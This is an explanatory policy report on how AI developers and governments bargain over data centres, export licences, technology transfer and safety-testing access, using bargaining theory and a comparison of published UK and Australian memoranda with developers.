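# Bargaining over technology transfer and safety practices in partnerships between AI developers and governments or domestic companies

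## Who bargains with whom, and over what?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. A government or business that wants such a system and cannot build one must negotiate with one of them. The resulting agreements cover anything from chatbot accounts for schoolteachers to data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. They settle who operates the systems, what technical knowledge changes hands, who tests the models for dangerous abilities, and who can cut off the supply. Some are contracts with prices and dates, while others are memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which state what two parties intend to do and usually have no legal force.

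OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has offered such agreements to countries since May 2025. It is still unclear whether the countries that sign can bargain for more than a subscription, namely for knowledge they keep and a part in testing the models they come to rely on.

### The three parties

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It offers its models and the engineers who know how to build them, and wants money and long-term customers in return. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that deals with countries could give developers a lasting defence against competitors at a time when rival models may become interchangeable. A country that has bought a data centre suited to one company's models will not switch easily.

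The *local partner* is the government, state-backed body or domestic company that makes the agreement with the developer. Examples are the technology company G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the software company SAP in Germany. A partner can offer money, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that followed a workshop in June 2026, finds that governments mostly want to manage their dependence on foreign suppliers, keep the value of their data and markets from going abroad, and get AI that suits local conditions. Dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks or AI agents that escape control, have had little place in these debates because many governments regard them as remote, but a partner that never asks for a role in safety testing is unlikely to get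 one.

The developer's *home government*, the government of the country where the developer is based, can legally restrict what the developer supplies abroad. In most of these deals that is the United States, whose main instrument is export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It can also negotiate in its own right. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's present term for AI.) Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000 of the chips, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

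The American government promotes AI exports while also controlling who receives them. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data storage, models, security and applications (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). It named the first 33 groups in November. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers, and those that buyers choose will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Also in November, the department tightened its controls with a rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place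 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

Leicht points out that closeness to Washington brings a developer financial and diplomatic help and smoother treatment under export rules, but puts off buyers who have grown wary of American leverage. The home government may also be the customer, as when the US Department of Defense buys a model from an American company.

### What the developer can supply

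*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Inference* is running a trained model to answer requests. The possible forms of supply can be ordered so that each leaves the partner less vulnerable than the last if the supplier withdraws.

| What the developer supplies | What the partner has | What the partner could still do if the supplier left |
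|---|---|---|
| Use over the internet | Accounts | Keep its own files and its staff's skills, and subscribe elsewhere |
| A customised product | Accounts, plus the data and instructions that shaped the product | Rebuild the service on another company's model |
| Inference in a local data centre | A site on its own soil, and perhaps the chips | Run a different model there, if it controls the chips and can maintain them |
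| Weights held locally | A working copy of the model | Go on running that version, without the developer's updates |
| The right to modify the model | The copy, and permission to retrain it | Adapt it to new tasks and languages and correct some of its faults |
| The know-how to train a model | Methods, code and experienced people | Build a successor, given enough chips, data and money |

The published country deals are mostly in the upper half of this table. In Malta, OpenAI combined a national AI course with free online access to its tools for citizens. Estonia has ChatGPT Edu, a product for education, in every secondary school. Abu Dhabi has gone further with a pilot that checks permit applications against government rules. The pilot runs on chips inside the UAE through OpenAI's local inference service, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*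 (2026).

The widest gap in the sequence is between local inference and locally held weights. A data centre can run a model only if the weights are on its machines, so local inference already puts them physically in the host country. But the developer can encrypt the weights and keep the keys, which leaves the host unable to run the model on its own. Weights are therefore "held locally" only if the partner itself can load and run them. Leicht notes that even the large exported sites need maintenance and a continuing supply of models.

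A country can cross that gap without bargaining by downloading an *open-weight model*, one whose weights its developer has published so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. Licences often allow modification too, but the strongest models are not open. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects countries to arrange assured access to foreign models while building domestic capacity, including modified open models, in case someone cuts that access off. It adds that many governments have yet to work out which of their uses need a frontier model and which need only a weaker one. The answer determines how much a deal with a frontier developer is worth to them.

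*Technology transfer*, in the strict sense, means passing on the know-how to build, run or change a technology without the supplier. Using a product does not count. A civil servant who learns to write good instructions for ChatGPT gains a useful skill, but that brings their ministry no closer to running a model by itself.

### Three types of deal, and one programme

Leicht sorts country-level deals by how much computing power they include. Broad computing deals, which he calls "sovereign compute", supply enough chips to train and run models for almost any purpose. His example is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, where G42 hopes eventually to train its own models. Narrow computing deals supply enough to run models for particular tasks. His example, offered with some hesitation, is Stargate UK, which he puts at the equivalent of 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly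 used as a unit of computing power), set aside for specific public-sector uses. OpenAI was more tentative in *Introducing Stargate UK*, saying it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential to grow to 31,000.

In software-only deals, developers work with local organisations to adapt and deploy existing products. OpenAI announced one such deal with Chile on 17 November 2026. The two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, as well as training for civil servants and mentoring for start-ups. The MoU commits neither side to invest or buy, and the parties will agree later on what each provides. Leicht doubts that software alone locks customers in for long. With so few commitments, the developer can also leave easily.

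All three deals belong to OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI (2025) launched on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank in the United States. The company offered to help governments build data centres on their own territory, to provide a ChatGPT adapted to each country's language and culture, to keep developing its security and safety controls, and to set up national start-up funds using both local capital and its own. Partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in a first phase and promised to coordinate with the US government. Axios's *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* notes that the government's export powers would help determine where the technology could go, and that the launch left open how far OpenAI would let a country customise ChatGPT.

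Eleven countries had formed partnerships with OpenAI by January 2026, according to the company's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). The partnerships with Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom involved new data-centre capacity. Those with Estonia, Greece, Ireland and Italy consisted of software, training and help for start-ups. In Germany, OpenAI planned to reach government agencies through a cloud service that SAP runs under German rules. In Norway and the UAE, OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centres and become the centres' first customer, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. These two countries would therefore host OpenAI's computing as well as being its clients.

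In April 2026 OpenAI paused its infrastructure project Stargate UK, saying it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). A few days later it also paused Stargate Norway (Structure Research, *OpenAI suspends Stargate UK, Norway projects; Microsoft steps in on one*, 2026). OpenAI never took up the chips it had arranged for in Britain, though it says it is still exploring the UK project (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*).

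Growth since then has come mostly from lighter arrangements. Malta signed in May 2026. Singapore joined the programme's education strand the same month, following eight earlier partners that include Jordan, Kazakhstan and Slovakia (OpenAI, 2026). With Chile, the programme has reached at least thirteen countries, not counting those that take part only in education. The UAE is the exception to the shift towards software. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts Chile's agreement with the four further deals that Abu Dhabi signed with OpenAI in the same month.

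### Control, know-how and testing

Announcements of these partnerships tend to conflate three things. Control of operation is the power to start, stop, configure and update the system. Transfer of know-how covers what the partner learns and could use without the supplier. Responsibility for safety testing is the duty to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, along with the access needed to do so.

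A partner can get any one of these without the others. The UK AI Security Institute tests models that the British state neither owns nor runs. A company that downloads an open-weight model fully controls how it runs and becomes responsible for checking how it behaves, but may learn very little about how the developer trained it. A country can host a large data centre while the developer keeps all three.

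OpenAI's launch offer, for example, blurred the differences between data centres, the "sovereignty of a country's data", customisation and safety controls by listing them together as benefits. Under safety, OpenAI promised to keep investing in its own controls and invited collaboration on future "democratic input". The list did not include giving the partner model weights or training know-how, or letting the partner do its own testing.

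Words such as "oversight" and "security" also need careful reading, because they can describe arrangements that do not cover the AI model itself. In the Abu Dhabi pilot, officials make the final decision on each permit and can trace every assessment to the rule behind it. This gives them control over the permits, but OpenAI still controls the model. Qatar's chip deal comes with what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls rigorous security requirements, which cover physical and remote access and the identity of customers. These requirements protect the chips against diversion and misuse but do not include testing what models running on them can do.

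### What "sovereign AI" means

Governments and developers describe the aim of these deals as "sovereign AI". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, defines it as a country's ability "to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests". These abilities have very different requirements. A country can influence AI by persuading a foreign company to improve its chatbot's command of the national language, but almost no country can develop a competitive model.

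Sellers use the word "sovereign" loosely. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as helping governments "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", but coordination with another government is in tension with sovereignty. Leicht argues that developers can call their data-centre deals sovereign because they offer more sovereignty than a business subscription does. The deals fall well short of what a country would mean by a sovereign supply of food or energy.

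Part of the dispute is about how self-sufficient a country can be. Chatham House argues that no country, including the United States and China, can be fully self-sufficient in AI, because the supply chains for chips, materials, data and talent are too entangled. If so, sovereignty is a matter of degree, and the question is which dependencies a country can accept. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests "AI agency" as a better name for the goal, meaning the ability to carry out choices in line with national interests. This goal is more realistic but harder to check, since a country may seem to have agency until a supplier refuses it something. In 2026, for example, the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. The programme reports that reaction abroad focused more on Washington's "kill switch" over AI than on the model's dangers.

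Chatham House recommends four ways for middle powers to gain more control: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, pool sovereignty with other countries, or spread purchases among suppliers from several countries. Treating alignment with a superpower as a route to sovereignty implies a broad definition of the term. Stargate UAE easily meets that definition, but it would not meet one that requires the service to keep running if the supplier leaves, because the site depends on OpenAI for its models.

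## What decides which side gets the better terms?

Stargate UAE needs OpenAI's models, and OpenAI needs sites with plenty of power and customers who will pay for years. The terms of such a deal depend largely on each side's *fallback*, which is what it can get if the two fail to agree. A developer might offer the same chips and engineers to another country. A local partner might turn to another developer, run an open-weight model or go without.

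### How two sides split a gain

The usual starting point is a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash looked for a division that would satisfy a few conditions. Two rational people would not settle for one deal if another made both of them better off. If their situations were identical, they would gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still included it. The answer also could not depend on the scale used to measure each person's satisfaction. Only one deal meets all these conditions, and it is the one that maximises this product:

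(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks, so each bracket is one side's gain from agreeing. The product of two numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal. So if the sides can pay each other in money, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which is whatever the deal adds beyond the two fallbacks.

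Suppose a partnership is worth 100, in any unit of money, and the local partner must first spend 30 on a data centre. The developer's fallback is worth 20 and the partner's is worth 10. If they settle terms before the partner builds, 70 remains after the building cost. Subtracting both fallbacks leaves a surplus of 40, which they split equally. The developer gets 20 + 20 = 40, and the partner gets 10 + 20 = 30 after paying for the data centre.

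Nash also showed that when money can change hands, the two sides first choose the package with the greatest total value and then use payments to divide that value. Bargaining strength then affects the price of the package but not its contents. Suppose the partner values early access for its safety institute at 12, and granting it costs the developer 4. The deal includes access, and the partner pays 8 for it, which leaves each side 4 better off. But if training know-how is worth 15 to the partner and would cost the developer 40 in lost future sales, no price suits both, however strong the partner is. These invented figures show how a partner could get safety testing but no technology transfer.

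Two things weaken this reassuring result for testing. First, tests also protect people in other countries. The bargainers have no reason to count that benefit, so they may leave out testing that would be well worth doing for the world as a whole. Second, many agreements, such as OpenAI's memorandum with Chile, involve no payment. Without money the sides have to barter, as in Nash's example, where Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. A partner that wants testing but offers no money must offer something else the developer values, such as data or a public endorsement.

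The formula rests on Nash's strong assumption that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. A developer that has negotiated with a dozen governments is probably more skilled than a ministry negotiating for the first time, and it knows far more about its next model. Nash's conditions for a solution are also open to dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky, in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), used different conditions and derived a different solution, also unique. In the example above, both solutions give the same division because money can move between the sides one for one.

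### Paying first and bargaining afterwards

Now suppose the two sides sign a memorandum that leaves prices for later, and the partner builds at once, spending 30 that it can't recover. If the data centre has no other use, the partner would still get only 10 without a deal, and the developer would get 20. They now bargain over the full 100, so the surplus is 70 and each side takes half. The developer gets 55 and the partner gets 45, which is only 15 after the building cost.

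Economists call it *hold-up* when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot recover. The sides shared the building cost equally through the price when they settled terms first, but the partner bears all of it if they bargain afterwards.

The partner still goes ahead in this case, because 15 is better than 10, but a stronger partner with a fallback of 30 might not. If the sides settle terms before the spending, the surplus is 20, so the developer gets 30 and the partner 40. If they bargain afterward, the developer gets 45 and the partner 55, which leaves the partner with 25 after the building cost. The partner can foresee this and refuses the deal, because 25 is less than its fallback, even though settling terms first would have left each side 10 better off.

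With these numbers, hold-up prevents a worthwhile deal whenever the partner's fallback is between 20 and 50. Below 20, the partner signs and accepts poor terms, and above 50, there is no surplus to share. If the partner's fallback is 10, binding terms gain it 15 and the developer loses 15. If the fallback is 30, the partner and the developer each gain 10, because without binding terms there would be no deal.

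The problem is smaller if the data centre has other uses. Each unit of spending the partner could recover elsewhere raises its final share by half a unit. The partner with a fallback of 30 would find the deal just acceptable if it could recover 10 of the 30 it spent.

People do not behave quite as the formula predicts. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that Hoppe and Schmitz published in 2011, in which a seller could invest before a buyer named a price. Without a contract, a purely selfish buyer would exploit the investment, so a selfish seller should never make it, but sellers invested in 41.5% of the pairs. With a renegotiable option contract, the figure rose to 67.2%. Profit-maximising AI agents in the 2026 study never invested without a contract. It is hard to know whether a finance ministry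 would behave more like the people or the AI agents.

According to the study, options and damages clauses can protect an investment that mainly raises its owner's returns, even if the parties may renegotiate later, but they may do little for one that mainly benefits the other side. A data centre for a country's own hospitals and ministries is closer to the first kind. One that a country builds so that OpenAI can be its first customer, as in Norway and the UAE, is less protected.

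Hold-up can also lead a partner to invest less rather than not at all. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) models businesses that build software on an AI company's platform. In the model, they invest more if they can move their work elsewhere, and less than would be best for everyone if the platform takes part of the return. Their position worsens as records and user relationships tied to one platform come to matter more than portable code. A country that buys only software has no data centre to lose, but it faces the same risk because its staff may spend years building services around a single supplier.

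### When the home government must consent

A deal that includes advanced American chips may need Washington's permission. Suppose the home government can block the deal, gets nothing if it fails, and bargains as an equal. Nash's formula extends naturally to three parties by maximising the product of their gains, so they split the surplus equally. If terms are settled first and the partner's fallback is again 10, each party gains a third of the surplus of 40, or 13.3. The table shows each party's outcome in every case.

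| Partner's fallback | When they bargain | Developer | Partner, after building cost | Home government | Does the partner sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Before the spending | 40 | 30 | – | Yes |
| 10 | After the spending | 55 | 15 | – | Yes |
| 30 | Before the spending | 30 | 40 | – | Yes |
| 30 | After the spending | 45 | 25 | – | No |
| 10 | Before, with consent needed | 33.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | Yes |
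| 10 | After, with consent needed | 43.3 | 3.3 | 23.3 | No |

The last row is the most worrying for a weak partner. It would have accepted hold-up by the developer alone, but hold-up by two parties leaves it with less than its fallback. Such a partner should want the export licence before it pays for the building. Even with a licence, some risk remains because the home government can change its mind, as the US government did in June 2026.

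The home government can take its share in forms other than money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes access to models as an instrument of "alignment diplomacy", in which the supplier's government trades access for political commitments, and reports that the UAE accepted terms of this kind in its partnership with the United States. Such commitments can be a large concession by a partner even if they don't appear in its contract with the developer.

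The direction in which the shares move is more reliable than their exact sizes. If the developer and its government negotiated as one party, the surplus would again be split two ways, and the partner would get 30 instead of 23.3. Bargaining theory also gives much less definite predictions for three parties than for two. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe an example in which three players take turns proposing a division, and any division can be a stable outcome unless the players are very impatient.

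### Patience, and offers from elsewhere

Nash's formula leaves out the negotiation itself. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modeled it as two sides taking turns to make offers. Each can accept the other's offer or reject it and make its own, but every delay makes an eventual deal worth less. The side making an offer therefore need only match what the other would get by rejecting it and waiting. The two agree immediately, on terms that reflect how much each would have lost by waiting.

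If two sides discount the future at rates r₁ and r₂, and offers follow each other quickly, the first side's share comes to r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), so the more patient side gets the larger share. A developer that discounts at 5% a year, facing a partner that discounts at 10%, would get two-thirds of what the two sides are dividing. A minister who wants an announcement before an election is likely to be impatient, and so is a developer racing a rival for the same market.

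The result depends on the kind of cost that delay imposes. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a version in which each round of talks costs each side a fixed sum, such as lawyers' fees. The side with the lower cost then gets all or nearly all of the gain, even if the difference is tiny, though real negotiations are unlikely to be that lopsided.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that taking turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model, leads to Nash's division as the gaps between offers shrink. It also shows that the right fallback to use in Nash's formula depends on why the sides want to agree. If they fear that an outside event will end the talks, the fallback is what each would have after a collapse. If they mainly dislike delay, it is what each receives while the talks continue. By contrast, an offer that one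 side could take by walking away changes the deal only if it is better than what that side would get by staying, in which case the other side has to match it.

This changes the worked example. Suppose neither side receives anything during the talks, both are equally patient, and the developer could get 20 by leaving and the partner 10. If they settle terms before the spending, they divide the 70 equally, 35 each. Both get more than they would by leaving, so neither can credibly threaten to leave. Raising the partner's outside offer from 10 to 30 would not change the split, but raising it to 45 would give the partner 45 and the developer 25.

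For a government, the kind of alternative therefore matters as well as its value. A ministry that already runs an adequate open-weight model benefits from it while the talks continue, which improves its terms immediately. A quotation from a rival developer helps only if the ministry would accept it. Even an acceptable rival may be subject to the same home government as the first developer. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China.

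*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the point about outside offers in the laboratory and found that it predicted bargainers' behavior better than the usual practice of treating every outside offer as a fallback in Nash's formula. The theory is less settled, because if a party can make an offer, hear it refused and leave at once, its threat that the offer is final may become believable. A developer that sells to many countries has another reason to hold firm, since the next government will ask for any concession this one gets.

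### What a contract cannot cover

The partner could avoid hold-up by settling every term before it builds, but it does not yet know all the terms it will need. A contract can specify a price and a number of chips much more easily than access to models that nobody has trained yet, or tests for abilities that nobody has seen.

Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), built a theory around gaps in contracts. They separate the specific rights that a contract lists from the *residual rights* to decide everything else. When listing every right would cost too much, one party may do better to buy all the residual rights over an asset, which is how they define ownership. Hart later illustrated the theory with a power plant next to a coal mine. Their owners can sign a long-term contract, but the mine's owner decides how the mine is used in any situation the contract doesn't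 cover.

In an AI partnership, these leftover decisions include when to retire a model, which version comes next and how much computing capacity each customer gets at a busy time. The developer makes them if it controls the weights, however much the partner spent on the building. Under the theory, this arrangement may be right. Giving one side ownership takes control away from the other, so ownership should go to the party whose control adds more to the joint result than the other party's loss of control takes away. That is a reasonable argument for leaving a frontier model with the company that keeps improving it, and it would also give the partner the records, instructions and adaptations that its own staff produce.

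Oliver Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to cases with many assets and owners. Ownership affects each side's bargaining power because it changes what that side could do alone, according to a VoxEU account of their work. One conclusion is that assets worth much more together should have a single owner. A data centre fitted out for one company's models and the weights of those models are a fair example, but many country deals divide them. If the developer owned both, the partner would have little control over a site in its own country, while giving both to the partner would include the weights, which developers have rarely offered.

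Another difficulty with know-how is that buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in a 1962 essay on invention. A developer can show that its model works by offering a trial account, which reveals little about how it trained the model. But to show what its training methods are worth, it would have to explain which data helped and which experiments failed, and that would give away much of what it hoped to sell.

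The developer could get around this by disclosing its methods in stages, accepting payment that depends on results, or lending the partner engineers for a fixed period. All of these need trust or a court that both sides respect. The developer also can never take the knowledge back, and would have to worry about where it went next. Ordinary access therefore has a clear commercial advantage over technology transfer, even when the partner is willing to pay well. Testing can raise a milder version of the same problem if testers need to see how the developer's safeguards work.

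### The obsolescing bargain

Governments have long bargained with foreign companies over technology, and for much of the twentieth century the company bore the risk of hold-up. Raymond Vernon called this pattern the *obsolescing bargain* in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A mining company can choose among several countries and has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it. Local firms meanwhile learn the business, the profits start to look excessive, and the government raises taxes or seizes the mine.

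Many governments nationalised foreign mines and oil operations in the early 1970s, which seemed to support Vernon's argument, but the outcomes varied. Chile nationalised the copper operations of two American companies. Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received none. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs out, cancelling investments and enlisting the US government.

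Fagre and Wells put the theory to a harder test in manufacturing in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (1982), measuring success by how much of a local subsidiary the foreign company owned. The company's share was affected by its level of technology, the distinctiveness of its products, how much the subsidiary exported to the rest of the group, and competition from other multinationals. The size of the investment appeared to have no significant effect, so governments may not win better terms simply by attracting a larger project.

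Kobrin, in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power helped explain the results, but he did not find the inherent decline in the company's position seen in mining and oil. Host countries could gain power when a technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to a global network. Where technology kept changing, the company's power declined very slowly and could even grow. About a third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil or Mexico, but accounting for this did not change the main findings.

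Vernon anticipated part of this in *Sovereignty at Bay*, where he accepted that a more demanding technology could restore a company's early advantage. Kobrin notes that oil companies regained some power when drilling moved into deep and difficult waters.

These studies fit AI imperfectly because they mostly measure ownership of a local subsidiary, and a developer can control a service in a country without owning anything there. Applying their lesson to AI would mean looking at who holds the weights, who can test the models and what the local engineers have learned. A company that keeps supplying new technology that its host cannot reproduce has less to fear from renegotiation, and this mechanism applies to AI more readily than the ownership measure.

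### Does the bargain reverse for AI?

In a typical computing deal, the partner supplies the land, the power and much of the money, all of which stay in its country. The developer supplies a model that it can update, restrict or stop updating from abroad. Vernon's sequence would then be reversed, and the host would have the most bargaining power before it builds. Something similar happened in the Mexican car industry, according to a study cited by Eden and colleagues. Mexico's government had the most power when foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market. The carmakers grew stronger once they had ties with local suppliers and dealers, and the promise of more technology kept the government interested.

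OpenAI's pauses in Britain and Norway show how easily a developer can step back before it has committed much. The harm to the partner depends on what else it can do with the site. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, reports that American frontier developers have tied up most of their training capacity through 2027 in long contracts with other suppliers. Gulf data centres can still look for businesses that want to run models, but they must compete with sites in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Competition from older equipment makes it harder to win these customers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the full cost of computing on new chips in 2026 at 3.2 times the running cost of older fleets whose owners have already covered the purchase price. A new national data centre that loses its main customer may therefore have to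 sell capacity well below cost.

It would still have some value, though. The same scenario analysis predicts that state-owned computing fleets will run open-weight models for local users, at prices that need not recover the original cost. A partner that can do this keeps some bargaining power after building its fleet.

The next model gives the developer more lasting bargaining power. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models AI systems as assets whose value depends on how they compare with their competitors, so an older model loses value when better ones are released, even though its weights have not changed.

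Holding the weights locally still helps a partner when a contract comes up for renewal. In a renewal dispute, as in a strike, each side's relevant fallback is what it has to live on until the dispute ends. Suppose a renewed service would be worth 100 a year, the data centre is already paid off and the developer could earn 20 elsewhere. A partner with only accounts might have just 10 a year while the talks are stuck, and Nash's formula would give it 45. A partner with a working copy worth 40 would get 60. This advantage shrinks with each new generation of models, and if the copy has aged and is worth only 20, the partner gets 50.

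Several things limit the reversal. Chips age too, and each time the partner replaces them, it can bargain again before it spends. Developers compete for countries, and one that exploited its first customers would find later ones more cautious. Which way bargaining power shifts also depends on who paid for the site. American companies are to operate some of the new data centres in Qatar, and any money they invest there is exposed to the kind of pressure Vernon described. A government that seized such a site would get the machines without new models or replacement parts, and it could expect a response from Washington much as Canada did.

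International law gives the partner little help. Sauvant and Wells observe in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* (2021) that investment treaties now protect foreign investors from governments that want to renegotiate, so governments must get the first contract right. A state fund that builds a data centre at home is not a foreign investor there, so it cannot use these treaties against a developer that withholds its next model. It has to secure any protection it wants in the contract before it orders the chips.

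## What do the published memoranda commit each side to?

Britain signed memoranda with four AI developers in 2025, and Australia signed one with Anthropic in April 2026. The two governments have published all five. Each is a page or two long and includes a statement that it has no legal force. None contains a penalty, a dispute procedure or a deadline for either side, so none would protect a partner that had already started building.

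The wording still varies a good deal in precision. A developer that will not accept a legal obligation may accept fairly precise non-binding wording.

### Testing

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides to little on testing. OpenAI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that they "will collaborate" to understand what models can do and what security risks they pose. They then listed what this "may include", such as a larger partnership between OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and "a new technical information sharing programme". OpenAI could decline to set up the programme, or share very little through it, and still comply with the text. The memorandum does not define technical information or mention access to models before release.

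The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) hedges twice on research with AISI, which joint security work with the Canadian developer "may include exploring". The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is firmer. It states that the company and DSIT "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI, though that collaboration already existed.

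Google DeepMind made the strongest commitment. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models", without the qualifier "may". The memorandum does not specify whose requests AISI's would take priority over, or whether access would start before a model's release. "Technical access" could mean an ordinary connection to the finished product or a version without its safeguards, and testers can learn far more from the second. The American safety institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were clearer on timing, covering major new models both before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

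Australia got less in the memorandum its government published (Australian Government, 2026). The main clause of the safety section has no verb. It lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's own AI Safety Institute, to promote a shared understanding of capabilities and risks. The words "testing" and "evaluation" do not appear in the document.

In June 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed a memorandum with Microsoft to develop ways of testing models together, including how safely they behave in different languages (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). According to TechNode Global, the partners will also write a white paper and explore a framework for how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for testing. This work comes before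 access, because Singapore is still working out what to ask for. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Microsoft sells other companies' models through its cloud, but it seems unlikely that it could promise anyone early access to them.

Singapore's agreement with Anthropic followed in October. It covers testing and evaluation but gives no priority access to models before their commercial release, as Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, explained at an event reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. Co-founder Ben Mann said at the same event that when Anthropic trains a new model, nobody knows exactly what it can do, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test a model before its release.

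Singaporean investment in Anthropic did not change what the memorandum commits each side to, either. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February. But GIC and the ministry that signed the memorandum are separate bodies, and they may never have linked the investment to the agreement.

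### Know-how, investment and procurement

None of the five published texts mentions model weights, training methods or source code. OpenAI came closest to technology transfer when it agreed that its infrastructure work "may include" efforts to strengthen Britain's ability to train, evaluate and deploy new models. Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to government departments and the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools.

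Cohere made the most definite promise about skills. It "will provide" its latest models and expert support to researchers on two government fellowship schemes, one that teaches AI skills to specialists in other fields and one that brings AI researchers from overseas to work in Britain. Cohere's experts will mostly teach fellows how to use the company's models. British scientists also get priority access to Google DeepMind's research tools, such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, which is again use of a product.

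On investment, OpenAI agreed to help identify "potential routes" to the infrastructure Britain wanted, and perhaps to explore taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. Australia obtained a more useful commitment, that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for data-centre developers. This requires nothing of the company until it builds a data centre, but a minister could then compare its conduct with a written standard.

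| | UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | UK and Cohere, June 2025 | UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | No legal effect intended |
| Testing | Continued research with AISI | Possible research with AISI | Possible information-sharing programme with AISI | Priority technical access for AISI, and joint research | Technical exchanges with safety institutions |
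| Know-how | Tools for start-ups and universities, as a topic to explore | Models and expert support for research fellows | Possible skills workshops and help with training models | Possible engineering help, and priority access to science tools | Support for skills, and steps towards access to Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Local investment | Infrastructure as a topic to explore | No specific plan | Possible part in AI Growth Zones | Support for automated laboratories, with no financial commitment | Operations to follow the government's data-centre expectations |
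| Procurement | Future decisions unaffected | Future decisions unaffected | Future decisions unaffected | No advantage or disadvantage in later competitions | No preferential treatment |
| Deadline | None | None | None | None, but a 36-month term | None |
| Remedy | None | None | None | None | None |

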